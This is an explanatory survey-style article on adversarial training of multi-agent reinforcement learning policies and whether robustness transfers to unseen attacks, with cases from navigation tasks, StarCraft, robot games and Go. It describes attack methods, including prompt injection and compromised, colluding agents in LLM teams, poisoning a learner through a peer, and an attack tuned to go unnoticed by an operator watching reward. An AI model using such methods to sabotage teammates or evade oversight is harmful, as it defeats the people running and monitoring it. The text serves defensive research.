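# Adversarial training of multi-agent policies and robustness to attacks not seen in training

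## What is a poisoned episode, and how can a multi-agent policy be attacked?

Adversarial training prepares a learned system for interference by exposing it to interference during training. In image recognition, engineers retrain a classifier on pictures altered to fool it. Researchers in reinforcement learning have applied the idea to systems that act, such as simulated robots, game players and teams of software agents. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually chooses the actions that brought more reward more often. Its policy is the resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. A multi-agent policy is a policy for an environment in which other agents also act, as teammates or opponents.

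To train a multi-agent policy to withstand attacks, a trainer can insert an attack into some of the training episodes. Those episodes are called poisoned, the others are called clean, and the policy or team in training is called the defender. It is much less clear whether this helps against attacks that the trainer left out. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of 57 papers on attacks and defences, states that adversarial training in deep reinforcement learning gives robustness only against the attack used in training, and cites a single earlier study for this.

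### Three agents and three landmarks

Farama's *Simple Spread*, a small test environment for cooperative learning, puts three agents on a plane with three landmarks. At every step, each agent receives 18 numbers: its velocity and position, the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents, and the contents of a communication channel. It then picks one of five moves (left, right, up, down, or none). An episode lasts 25 steps. All three agents share a reward that rises as the distance between each landmark and its nearest agent shrinks. An agent also loses a point when it collides with another. A good team sends one agent to each landmark, although the agents aren't assigned landmarks.

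The general form of such a task is a Markov game. There is a state of the world, every agent moves at once, and the state together with all the moves determines the odds of the next state and the rewards. In symbols,

$$G = (S, A^1, \dots, A^n, r^1, \dots, r^n, T, \gamma)$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A^i$ the moves open to agent $i$, $r^i$ its reward, and $T$ the function that gives the probability of each next state. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Agent $i$ looks for a policy $\pi^i$ that maximises its expected total reward,

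$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r^i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)\Big].$$

When each agent sees only part of the state and all agents share one reward, researchers use a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Standen and colleagues point out that this model does not include an attacker, because all its agents have the same goal. Researchers who study attacks on teams therefore have to add one.

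The part of the definition that matters most for security is that $T$ depends on everybody's moves. Suppose agents 2 and 3 have finished training and their policies no longer change. Agent 1 then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with transition probabilities

$$T_1(s' \mid s, a^1) = \sum_{a^2, a^3} T(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2, a^3)\, \pi^2(a^2 \mid s)\, \pi^3(a^3 \mid s).$$

An attacker who controls agent 1 can therefore run a standard learning algorithm on this problem, using the negative of the team's reward. This requires no special theory, only enough training against the other agents' fixed policies.

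### Self-play and the states it leaves out

Many multi-agent policies come from self-play, in which the learner trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Self-play needs no human games, and the opponents improve as the learner does. Cooperative teams usually learn in a similarly closed group, with the members adapting to one another.

Both procedures reward good average play across the situations that these particular partners produce. If a teammate deserted its landmark in one of 10,000 training episodes and the other two earned nothing in that episode, the team's average would fall by only 0.01%, leaving the learning algorithm almost nothing to correct. The trained network will still output a move when a teammate deserts, because it outputs a move for any 18 numbers, but hardly any feedback has shaped that move. An attacker searches for such a situation and steers the game into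 it, so a high average is weak evidence that the team will play well under attack.

In two-player zero-sum games, a policy at equilibrium guarantees a minimum result against every opponent. Self-play that reached equilibrium would therefore leave nothing to exploit, but in large games training stops well short of equilibrium.

### Where an attack can enter

A threat model is a description of what the attacker can change, how much, and what it knows about the defender. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks in a similar way, by the stage of the system's life cycle and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the defender's inner workings, and a black-box attacker does not.

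The least intrusive attacker is another player, which controls only its own legal moves and cannot tamper with the defender's sensors, network or messages. A fourth, hostile agent in *Simple Spread* could sit on a landmark or cause collisions. If someone has trained it to make this particular team fail, its policy is called an adversarial policy. Standen and colleagues rated this the most feasible kind of attack, since the attacker only has to take part, but also the most difficult and the least effective. They based these ratings on reading the literature, not on experiments comparing the attacks directly.

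An attacker has a better position inside the team, where it controls one member's moves while the teammates keep treating that member as a partner. In a milder version called action perturbation, which researchers have tried mostly on simulated robots, the defender picks a move and the attacker alters it, within some limit, before it takes effect.

Attacks on agents' observations have been studied the longest. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the common form, in which a compromised agent's policy receives $o + \delta$ instead of the true observation $o$, subject to $\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ keeps the change small, so that it resembles sensor error. For example, every landmark might appear slightly to the left of where it is. The attacker has access to the global state and the team's algorithms.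 Unusually, it tries to raise the team's safety costs while leaving the reward almost intact, so that an operator who watches only the reward notices nothing.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker with far less access. The attacker knows the number of agents, the length of their observations and the range of values in them. In one version it can read the observations before altering them, as an eavesdropper on a network might. In the other it alters them without reading them, like someone spoofing a GPS signal. All of these are called observation attacks, so robustness figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

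An attacker can alter a message that a teammate has sent or send a new one of its own. Standen and colleagues expected altered messages to be harder to defend against, because they still come from a trusted source. They also noted that agents often invent signalling codes that people cannot read, so the usual reason for keeping a change small and inconspicuous may not apply. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate the most damaging messages and found many of the communicating teams of the time vulnerable. An attacker can also learn which message to alter. In *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), this did about as much damage as altering a random message, or more, in almost all the scenarios tested, though the full set of refinements made attacks more effective in only half of thirty scenarios. Messages and observations overlap in practice, as in *Simple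 Spread*, where the 18 numbers each agent observes include the communication channel.

An attacker who controls the reward signal has to act while the defender is still learning, because a finished policy normally doesn't use rewards. The attack changes what the defender learns. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attackers who manipulate the reward mechanism directly and others who influence it indirectly from outside. It also covers an attack by Wu and colleagues on teams that learn offline, from a fixed record of past play.

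For language-model agents, a passage of text can be an observation, a message and an action at once. The budget $\epsilon$ has no neat equivalent for text, since a few words can reverse an instruction. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 300 attack cases against teams of such agents, assumes an attacker who knows each agent's role and tools but not the parameters of the underlying model. The attacker can add an instruction to the user's request or plant one in material that the agents retrieve, both of which are prompt injection. It can also use the request to claim to speak for someone in authority. Finally, it can rewrite the standing instructions of one or more agents, which is another way to create a compromised teammate: one agent may talk nonsense, two with similar jobs may contradict each other, or several may collude.

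Teams face an added danger because agents relay information to one another. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes how a compromised tool output, once summarized by one agent, can become an instruction to the next. The second agent never sees the original source and has little reason to distrust the summary.

### What one compromised teammate cost in 2022

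In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues measured how much damage a single compromised agent can do to its team. They trained teams with MADDPG and QMIX, two algorithms that were then standard, froze the policies, and let an attacker choose one member's moves. The first of three tasks was cooperative navigation, the game with three agents and three landmarks described earlier. In the second, physical deception, two agents must reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which landmark it is. The third was a three-against-three skirmish in the video game StarCraft II.

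The simplest of their four attacks replaced the member's moves at random times. A second waited for the moments that mattered. At each step it computed

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi^m(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi^m(a \mid s),$$

the gap between the probabilities of the member's most and least favoured moves, and it intervened only when the gap passed a threshold, on the reasoning that a strong preference marks a critical decision. The remaining two attacks were trained policies. One minimised the team's reward, and the other picked the moves that would shift the teammates' predicted behaviour furthest from normal.

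The strategically timed attack cut team reward by 33% in cooperative navigation, by 85% or slightly more in physical deception, and by 84% to 89.6% in StarCraft II. The StarCraft team won 95.5% of its battles without an attack, but only 18% when a white-box attacker replaced a quarter of one soldier's moves. (The paper's text gives 18% as the size of the drop, but its table lists it as the remaining win rate.) A black-box attacker, which had to reconstruct the team's policies by watching it play, lowered the win rate to 13.5%, so the attack hardly seems to require inside knowledge.

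The 33% figure understates the damage in navigation because reward there depends on distances. The average number of landmarks occupied fell by about 65%, from 1.61 to 0.56. Part of that drop comes from losing the work of one agent in three, and Liu and colleagues ran no comparison in which the third agent stood idle. But two healthy agents working at their usual rate would have occupied about 1.07 landmarks, so the traitor probably hurt the team more than an idle agent would have. Replayed episodes are consistent with this. In one, the traitor left a landmark just before a teammate reached its own, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode hovering between two empty landmarks.

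The choice of attack mattered mainly when interference was rare. When a quarter of the moves were replaced, random interference left 1.31 landmarks occupied and the best attack left 1.01. When every move was replaced, random interference left 0.50 occupied and the best attack left 0.49.

MADDPG and QMIX date from 2017 and 2018, and these percentages come from small networks of that period, so they are not estimates for current systems. The healthy agents had learned to rely on a partner that had never failed, and that weakness is less specific to the period.

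### Practice attacks and data poisoning

Liu and colleagues proposed accounting for the compromised teammate during training as the next step. In *Simple Spread*, the trainer could decide at random at the start of each episode whether to poison it. If so, an attack policy takes over one agent for the episode's 25 steps. The trainer scores the episode by the ordinary reward and updates only the healthy agents. Their goal hasn't changed, but they now earn more reward if they cover the landmarks the compromised agent leaves open. The same method works for other entry points, with a disturbed observation or a planted instruction in place of the compromised agent. Standen and colleagues reserve the term adversarial training for practice against such perturbations and call practice against a hostile agent competitive training, but the wider sense of adversarial training covers both. Such training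 can worsen a policy's performance. Among the defences they list, some did, others improved it, and for several nobody had checked.

In most of the security literature "poisoning" means something else. Data poisoning is the work of an outsider who corrupts the training so that the finished policy behaves as the outsider wishes. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version that looks very much like a poisoned episode from the outside. A victim learns alongside a peer, and the attacker controls the peer. It never touches the victim's rewards, its sensors or its learning algorithm. It has a target policy $\pi_2^\dagger$ that it wants the victim to adopt, and it solves

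$$\min_{\pi_1} \ \mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1, \pi_1^0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Opt}_2^{\epsilon}(\pi_1) \subseteq \Pi_2^\dagger(\pi_1).$$

Here $\pi_1^0$ is the peer's normal policy, and the cost measures how far the attacker departs from it, as a proxy for the risk of discovery. $\mathrm{Opt}_2^{\epsilon}(\pi_1)$ contains the victim's best replies to the altered peer, within a tolerance $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the perturbation budget above). The constraint requires every one of them to match the target policy in the states that actually come up. The victim's learning process works correctly, but the attacker has chosen the peer's behavior so that the victim learns the target policy. If a corrupted peer in the landmark game always occupied the left-hand landmark during training, the victim would learn to avoid that landmark and would leave it uncovered when later paired with a normal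 partner.

Such an attack may not exist for a given target. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method for doing so. But if the attacker can change both the rewards and how the environment works, an attack always exists.

In both adversarial training and data poisoning, the learner adapts to a misbehaving partner. In adversarial training, the trainer picks the partner, knows which episodes contain it, and wants the learner to adapt so that the team keeps performing under attack. In data poisoning, the adaptation harms the learner's policy. The distinction is less clear when a defender keeps learning from real attacks after deployment, because the attackers then supply part of its training data and can shape that data to teach a bad policy. Standen and colleagues excluded online training from their category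 of adversarial training for this reason.

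## What does the training promise about attacks left out of it?

A trainer who puts attacks into training episodes has to decide which attacks to include and how much each one counts towards the defender's score. According to *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026), existing methods either add attacks to the ordinary training episodes or train an attacker and a defender together as opponents in a game. The two approaches maximise different quantities, but neither includes a term for an attack that the trainer left out.

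### Averages and worst cases

Let $J(\pi, k)$ be the return that a defender with policy $\pi$ can expect under attack $k$. A trainer who uses a fixed mixture poisons a share $p$ of the episodes, draws each attack from a distribution $D$, and maximises

$$(1-p)\,J(\pi, \text{clean}) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{k \sim D}\big[J(\pi, k)\big].$$

This objective is an average over the attacks in the training mixture, so a gain against a common attack can offset a loss against a rare one. If the return is a success rate between 0 and 1, a policy that scores $v$ overall must have a success rate of at least $1 - (1-v)/w$ against an attack that fills a share $w$ of the episodes. The worst case is that all its failures are against that attack and it succeeds in all the remaining episodes. With an overall score of 0.91, the defender's success rate is at least 0.82 against an attack that fills half the episodes,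 but an attack that fills 9% of them could succeed every time. For an attack outside the mixture, $w$ is zero and the score gives no bound.

The minimax objective replaces the average with the worst case over an allowed set of attacks $\mathcal{K}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \ \min_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \ J(\pi, k).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form standard for image classifiers. An inner search looks for the small change to an image that most increases the network's loss, and an outer search adjusts the network to reduce that loss. In reinforcement learning, the same objective describes a two-player zero-sum Markov game, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) starts from this game.

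Clean episodes affect the score only if $\mathcal{K}$ includes the option of doing nothing and that option is the worst case. Two policies with the same worst case get the same score, although one may perform much better in clean episodes. Kazari and Dán note that policies trained this way typically play suboptimally when every teammate is cooperating.

### Taking turns

The order of the max and the min means that the defender commits to a policy before the attacker picks its best reply. A literal implementation would train a new attacker to completion after every small change to the defender, which usually takes far too much compute.

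*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), or RARL, introduced a cheaper procedure that alternates between the two:

1. Start both policies from random parameters.
2. Freeze the attacker. Play episodes against it and update the defender for a set number of rounds.
3. Freeze the defender. Play more episodes and update the attacker for a set number of rounds.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until neither policy changes much.

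Every episode in step 2 is poisoned, and the attack changes with each pass through the loop. Earlier alternating methods needed twice the usual number of training steps because each side had its own training phase, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025).

Simultaneous training drops the freezing. Both current policies play a batch of episodes, the trainer estimates from that batch which way each should move, and both move at once. Kazari and Dán write the two updates as

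$$\psi_{n+1} = \psi_n - \alpha_n\, \hat g_\psi, \qquad \omega_{n+1} = \omega_n + \beta_n\, \hat g_\omega,$$

where $\psi$ holds the attacker's parameters, $\omega$ the defender's, and each $\hat g$ is an estimated gradient. They set the attacker's step size $\alpha_n$ at least as large as the defender's $\beta_n$. The attacker then stays close to a best reply, and from its side the defender seems to be almost standing still.

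Rock-paper-scissors shows why it matters how fast the attacker learns relative to the defender. Suppose the defender always plays rock. The attacker learns to play paper, the defender retrains and switches to scissors, the attacker switches to rock, the defender to paper, the attacker to scissors, and the defender goes back to rock. After each round of retraining, the defender wins every game against the last attack and loses every game to the next one. It never learns the safe policy, which is to choose each move at random with probability one third. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, ran this game with four training schemes in which both sides learned at the same pace, some alternating and some simultaneous, and none came close to the safe policy. A fifth scheme did come close, in which the attacker computed its full best reply every time while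 the defender took only one small step, so no single attack could change the defender's policy much.

### Where the floor ends

Suppose training produces a policy whose worst return over $\mathcal{K}$ is 0.65. Its return is then at least 0.65 against every attack in $\mathcal{K}$, including attacks that never came up in a training episode. This is an advantage over the fixed mixture, because a trainer who allows any shift of the observations up to a budget $\epsilon$ doesn't have to list each shift.

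The floor does not apply to attacks outside $\mathcal{K}$. A guarantee against false observations does not cover a traitor, and a guarantee for budget $\epsilon$ does not cover $2\epsilon$. Enlarging $\mathcal{K}$ extends the guarantee to more attacks, but it can only lower the floor or leave it unchanged, because the attacker has more options. If $\mathcal{K}$ is large enough, the best available guarantee may be too low to be useful.

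The floor also depends on the inner search. If the search stops at an attack $\hat k$ when a worse one $k^*$ exists in the allowed set, then $J(\pi, \hat k) > J(\pi, k^*)$, and the reported floor is too high. Apart from sampling noise, an incomplete search can only make a defender look safer than it is.

Mądry and colleagues checked whether their search was missing much worse attacks. For each of several pictures, they started the search from 100,000 random points and found that the resulting damage was always similar, with no outliers. They concluded that much worse attacks are hard to find by following gradients, but conceded that isolated ones might still exist. An attack on a multi-agent policy is much harder to check this way because each search is a whole reinforcement learning run. In a game like Go, one run can take thousands of processor-days, so 100,000 restarts are impractical.

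### Three causes of failure

Kazari and Dán give three reasons why a minimax policy can fall short in practice. One is that it assumes the worst case. Training prepares the team for an adversary that tries to minimise the team's return, but a real intruder may have a different goal, and a teammate may misbehave only because its motor is broken. The floor still holds if $\mathcal{K}$ includes such behaviour, but the team may earn much less than it could have. In the game with three agents and three landmarks, a teammate with a broken motor might have stopped on a landmark, which it therefore covers. A team that expects sabotage could still send a second agent there and leave another landmark empty.

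The usual name for this shortfall is regret. For an attacker's behaviour $\rho$ it is

$$R_\rho(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \rho) - V(\pi, \rho),$$

the best return that any policy could earn against $\rho$ minus the return that $\pi$ does earn. For a single minimax policy, the upper bound that Kazari and Dán derive is as wide as the whole gap between the team's normal return and the lowest return that a saboteur could force on an undefended team. So the minimax objective by itself promises very little about milder attacks. (Their own method, BATPAL, trains against attackers of several severities partly for this reason.)

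The next cause is local optima. Both networks learn by small steps, and either can get stuck on a policy that no small step improves, even though a very different policy would do better. This can leave the defender with a mediocre policy, or make it look more robust than it is because the attacker has not found the worst attack allowed. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that training with an attacker that learns faster than the defender converges, on average, to the most robust policy, but their proof applies to policies stored as tables of probabilities and does not extend to neural networks. When Kazari and Dán tested this method in one StarCraft II battle, the resulting team won 64% of the time against its own training adversary and 0% against one that had learned elsewhere. Both adversaries controlled one soldier. If the allowed set included every way of playing that soldier, training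 had missed a far more damaging attack.

The last cause Kazari and Dán give is overfitting to one adversary. The attacker changes gradually during training, so the defender faces many slightly different versions of the same opponent. As in self-play, the defender's network gets hardly any feedback on situations outside that experience. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues found in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that agents that learn alongside each other can fit their policies to each other so closely that they generalise poorly. They devised joint-policy correlation to measure this effect.

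Overfitting and local optima are hard to separate. An attacker with a perfect search would immediately find and exploit an overfitted defender's weakness, and the defender would then have to fix it. Overfitting to one adversary can therefore persist only where the attacker's search is weak. The 64% and 0% figures in StarCraft II fit both explanations. This has some practical value for a trainer, because a longer or more varied search for attacks would help with both problems but not with the worst-case assumption.

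### A worked example

The success rates in this example are invented. Training can produce any of three policies, and there are two attacks, A and B. The last two columns give each policy's score under two training mixtures.

| Policy | Clean | Attack A | Attack B | Half clean, half A | Equal thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.533 |
| A-specialist | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.910 | 0.690 |
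| Generalist | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.733 |

Suppose the trainer knows only about attack A and trains half on clean episodes and half on A. The specialist scores highest, at 0.91. Its success rate against A is three times the ordinary policy's, and its clean performance is only three points lower, so the training looks like a great success to the trainer. Against B, however, the specialist succeeds 25% of the time, while the ordinary policy, which had no adversarial training, succeeds 35% of the time.

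Changing $p$ would not have made training select the generalist. The specialist outperforms the ordinary policy once about 5% of the episodes contain attack A, but the generalist never outperforms the specialist, because it does worse both in clean episodes and against A. The minimax objective fails in the same way if A is the only attack in the allowed set. It selects the specialist and gives a floor of 0.90, but the specialist falls below that floor under attack B.

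If the trainer adds B and gives each condition a third of the episodes, the generalist has the higher average score, 0.733. If clean episodes and A share the remainder equally, B must make up slightly more than a quarter of the training episodes before the generalist's average is higher. Under the minimax objective, the generalist is better once both attacks are in the allowed set, however rarely the trainer expects B to occur, because its worst case is 0.65 and the specialist's is 0.25.

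Real training adjusts a network step by step rather than choosing among three finished policies, so it may never reach the generalist even when the generalist would score best. Even so, success against A shows only that the defender learned from its training, and a test with B is needed to show whether the benefit carries over.

### What makes an attack new

"Unseen" covers a lot of ground. If a saboteur in the landmark game was the only attack in training, any of these would count as unseen:

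- Another saboteur, which the trainer produces with the same method from a different random start.
- The same saboteur at a new strength. For instance, it might control every move of the compromised agent when it controlled a quarter of them in training.
- A saboteur with a new strategy, such as blocking its teammates after a training in which saboteurs only deserted their landmarks.
- An attack through a new entry point, such as falsified observations or messages.
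- An adaptive attack, for which the attacker trains against the finished defender and looks for whatever still works.

The list runs roughly from the least to the most demanding test, but the order isn't strict. A new random start can produce a very different saboteur, and a weaker attack may be less familiar to the defender than a stronger one. Unlike the others, an adaptive attack is hard because the attacker chooses its strategy after the defender's training is finished, and that strategy may be a small variation on an old one. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that most of the reliable attacks on their defended Go programs belonged to the same family as the attack used in training. To human players, the variations were subtle and no harder to defend against.

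Tests that use new random starts are much weaker evidence of robustness to unseen attacks than tests that use adaptive attackers, even if both give a result of 80%.

### Measuring transfer

Transfer is an improvement, so measuring it takes an ordinary policy as well as a defended one, and both have to face the same unseen attack. In the invented example, a report that gave only the specialist's 0.25 against B would hide the fact that the training had made matters worse. A simple working measure is the transfer ratio,

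$$T = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{def}}, \text{unseen}) - J(\pi_{\text{ord}}, \text{unseen})}{J(\pi_{\text{def}}, \text{seen}) - J(\pi_{\text{ord}}, \text{seen})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the defender gained as much against the unseen attack as against the seen one, and 0 means that it gained nothing against the unseen attack. The specialist gained 0.60 against A and lost 0.10 against B, so its ratio is −0.17. If the generalist was trained on B, it has no ratio for B, and the trainer would need a third attack to test it.

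The ratio becomes unstable when the gain on the seen attack is small. It also doesn't show absolute performance, since a defender can have a ratio near 1 and still lose most of its games. Nor does it account for how little even the best defence can add when the unseen attack hardly hurts the ordinary policy. If the attack is adaptive, each policy should face an attacker trained against it, with the same amount of computing for both. Otherwise, an attacker trained against the defended policy may do badly against the ordinary one simply because it did not train against that policy.

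Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, dealt with the problem of attainable gains for image classifiers. They divided a model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy that a model can reach when it trains on that very attack:

$$\text{UAR}(k) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(k, \epsilon_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(k, \epsilon_i)}.$$

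Acc is the accuracy of the model under test, ATA is the best accuracy from direct training on attack $k$, and the sums run over six strengths, $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_6$. A score of 100 against an unseen attack would mean that the model did as well as if it had been trained on that attack. Kazari and Dán use a similar baseline for teams, a defender that knows the type of attack and has trained against it.

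Older results from Kang and colleagues show that choosing a training setup by its score on the seen attack can mean choosing one that does worse on unseen attacks. They trained classifiers against small changes to every pixel and tested them on six other attacks, including artificial fog, artificial snow and elastic warping. An ordinary model scored 7.3 on the seen attack and averaged 14.0 on the unseen ones. Training with changes of up to 4 units per pixel raised these scores to 72.1 and 42.3. With changes of up to 32 units, the seen score rose further to 88.1, but the unseen average fell to 31.8. The transfer ratio, which is the gain on unseen attacks divided by the gain on the seen one, therefore halved from 0.44 to 0.22.

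The six strengths in the formula matter too. Kang and colleagues show that one defender seems to resist elastic warping when it is slight but fails when it is strong, so testing only at a single low strength would have suggested that robustness transfers. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also recommends testing a wide range of strengths, and reports cases in which robustness to one kind of change reduced robustness to another. Multi-agent attacks also vary in strength, for example in the budget $\epsilon$ or the share of a teammate's moves that the attacker controls.

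### Exploitability and the price of an attack

A cross-attack table can cover only the attacks that somebody thought to put in it. Game theorists have a measure that doesn't depend on such a list. The exploitability of a policy is the gap between the result that perfect play would guarantee and the result that the policy gets against its worst possible opponent,

$$v^* - \min_{k} J(\pi, k),$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v^*$ is 0. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, and one who picks at random has an exploitability of 0. The minimum runs over all opponents that the rules allow, so the measure covers new strategies but not new entry points.

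Computing the worst opponent exactly requires going through the entire game tree, which is infeasible for Go, with its roughly $10^{170}$ decision points. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead froze the policy under test and trained an opponent against it, using a learning algorithm with search to get the best reply it could find. The result is a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is.

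The bound can be loose. In small games where the true exploitability was known, the trained opponent found 93% of a learned player's exploitability in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice. In a much larger poker game, where the true values were also known, it found 99% for a player who acted at random but only 69% for a player who always called. A method with a hand-written poker rule found 99% for the player who always called. If a trained attacker can miss almost a third of the exploitability of such a simple player, its failure to break a complicated defender is weak evidence that the defender is safe.

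Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play and another player who always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a player can be, although the first is clearly better. They suggest looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

Tseng and colleagues formalized this idea as training-compute robustness, the smallest amount of computing that can produce an attacker able to win a stated share of games while using no more computing per move than the defender. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because somebody may later find an attack that takes less computing. To compare systems of different sizes, one can express the computing used to produce the attacker as a percentage of that used to produce the defender.

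Measuring an attacker's training as a percentage of the defender's can make a barely trained defender look robust. Tseng and colleagues attacked a May 2024 version of KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than people do and had already trained against earlier attacks. Their attacker won 56% of games at the highest search setting and took 3,671 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to train, about 9% of KataGo's own training. They also attacked a Go program of their own with a different kind of network. That attacker won 78% at the same setting and took 2,632 GPU-days, or 467% of the defender's training. The second program took less compute to attack, but the percentage makes it look about fifty times as robust, only because it had so little training itself. Both the GPU-days and the percentage are worth reporting, and any comparison between defenders should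 give their attackers the same amount of compute.

### How many episodes a claim needs

Success rates are estimated from a limited number of test episodes. If the true rate is 50%, a test of 50 episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50} \approx 0.07$, so the 95% margin is about ±14 percentage points. Kazari and Dán ran each attack for 50 episodes, apparently repeating this for every possible victim in the team, and averaged the results. With five agents, that would give 250 episodes and a margin of about ±6 points, provided the episodes are independent and the success rates are similar across victims.

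Transfer is harder to establish than a single rate because it is a difference between two noisy rates. The specialist's drop against B, from 0.35 to 0.25, has a margin of about ±18 points with 50 episodes per policy, so the transfer ratio could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.1. The trainer would need about 160 episodes per policy to reduce the margin to the size of the drop, and more to be confident that the drop is real.

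The same training method can produce a better or worse defender from a different random start, so even 10,000 episodes with one defender give a precise measurement of that defender alone. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues averaged most of their results over five runs, a modest number but enough to show some of that variation. Attackers also vary between runs, and averaging their results can be misleading. If four attackers fail and a fifth wins every game, the defender has a serious weakness, even though the average attack success rate is only 20%.

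## Does training against a known opponent protect against the next one?

In two detailed lines of work, one with simulated robots and one with the board game Go, researchers trained a defender against one adversarial policy and then mounted an adaptive attack on it. The defenders learned to beat the opponents they had trained against, usually quickly, but then lost to new ones. In Go, how badly they lost depended heavily on the new attacker and on how far the defender searched ahead before each move.

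### The runner and the blocker

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the original robots' training. The new blocker received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The attack was black-box, with no limit on the number of games against the runner.

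An ordinary blocker won 48% of games against this runner, while the adversarial one won 87%. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and lay there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

The adversarial blocker won by using its own body to change what the runner observed. Gleave and colleagues tested this by hiding the blocker's position from the runner, replacing it with a fixed value. The blinded runner did much worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, but it beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time. Unfamiliar behavior, such as lying on the floor, did little harm by itself. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the runner when it could see them.

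The defence was to continue training the runner with the same procedure. In one version, the runner faced the adversarial blocker in every episode. In the other, it faced either the adversarial blocker or an ordinary one, chosen at random at the start of each episode. Both versions cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. The runner with mixed training kept more of that ability, although the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

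Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack once against each of the two defended runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. They also played differently, lying flat on the ground so that the runner tripped over them.

The transfer ratio defined earlier is zero or slightly negative, because the defended runner gained about 77 percentage points against the blocker it had trained with but nothing against a new blocker trained against the defended runner. The new blockers also beat the original, undefended runner, so the runner had probably been easy to trip from the start, and practice against the first blocker had not fixed this.

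Gleave and colleagues were more hopeful about the result. The defence seemed to stop attacks that rely on confusing the runner, since the next adversary had to make physical contact. The researchers suggested that repeated rounds of training might protect against a range of adversaries. That hope was reasonable, but the evidence came from one runner in one game. The robots were also clumsy by human standards, so their weakness might have come from poor play in general.

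### The ring of stones

That last possibility could be tested in Go, because the best Go programs play far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then checks how the most promising moves might turn out. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. For the December 2023 version of KataGo, 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

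The attacker had gray-box access to KataGo, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's parameters. In its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would. It trained first against early or weak settings of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points under the computer rules. It took just 20 GPU-days to train and won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the outcome. With the rule in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program,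 which found the cyclic attack.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. The stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player who fills the last empty point next to an opponent's group removes the whole group from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

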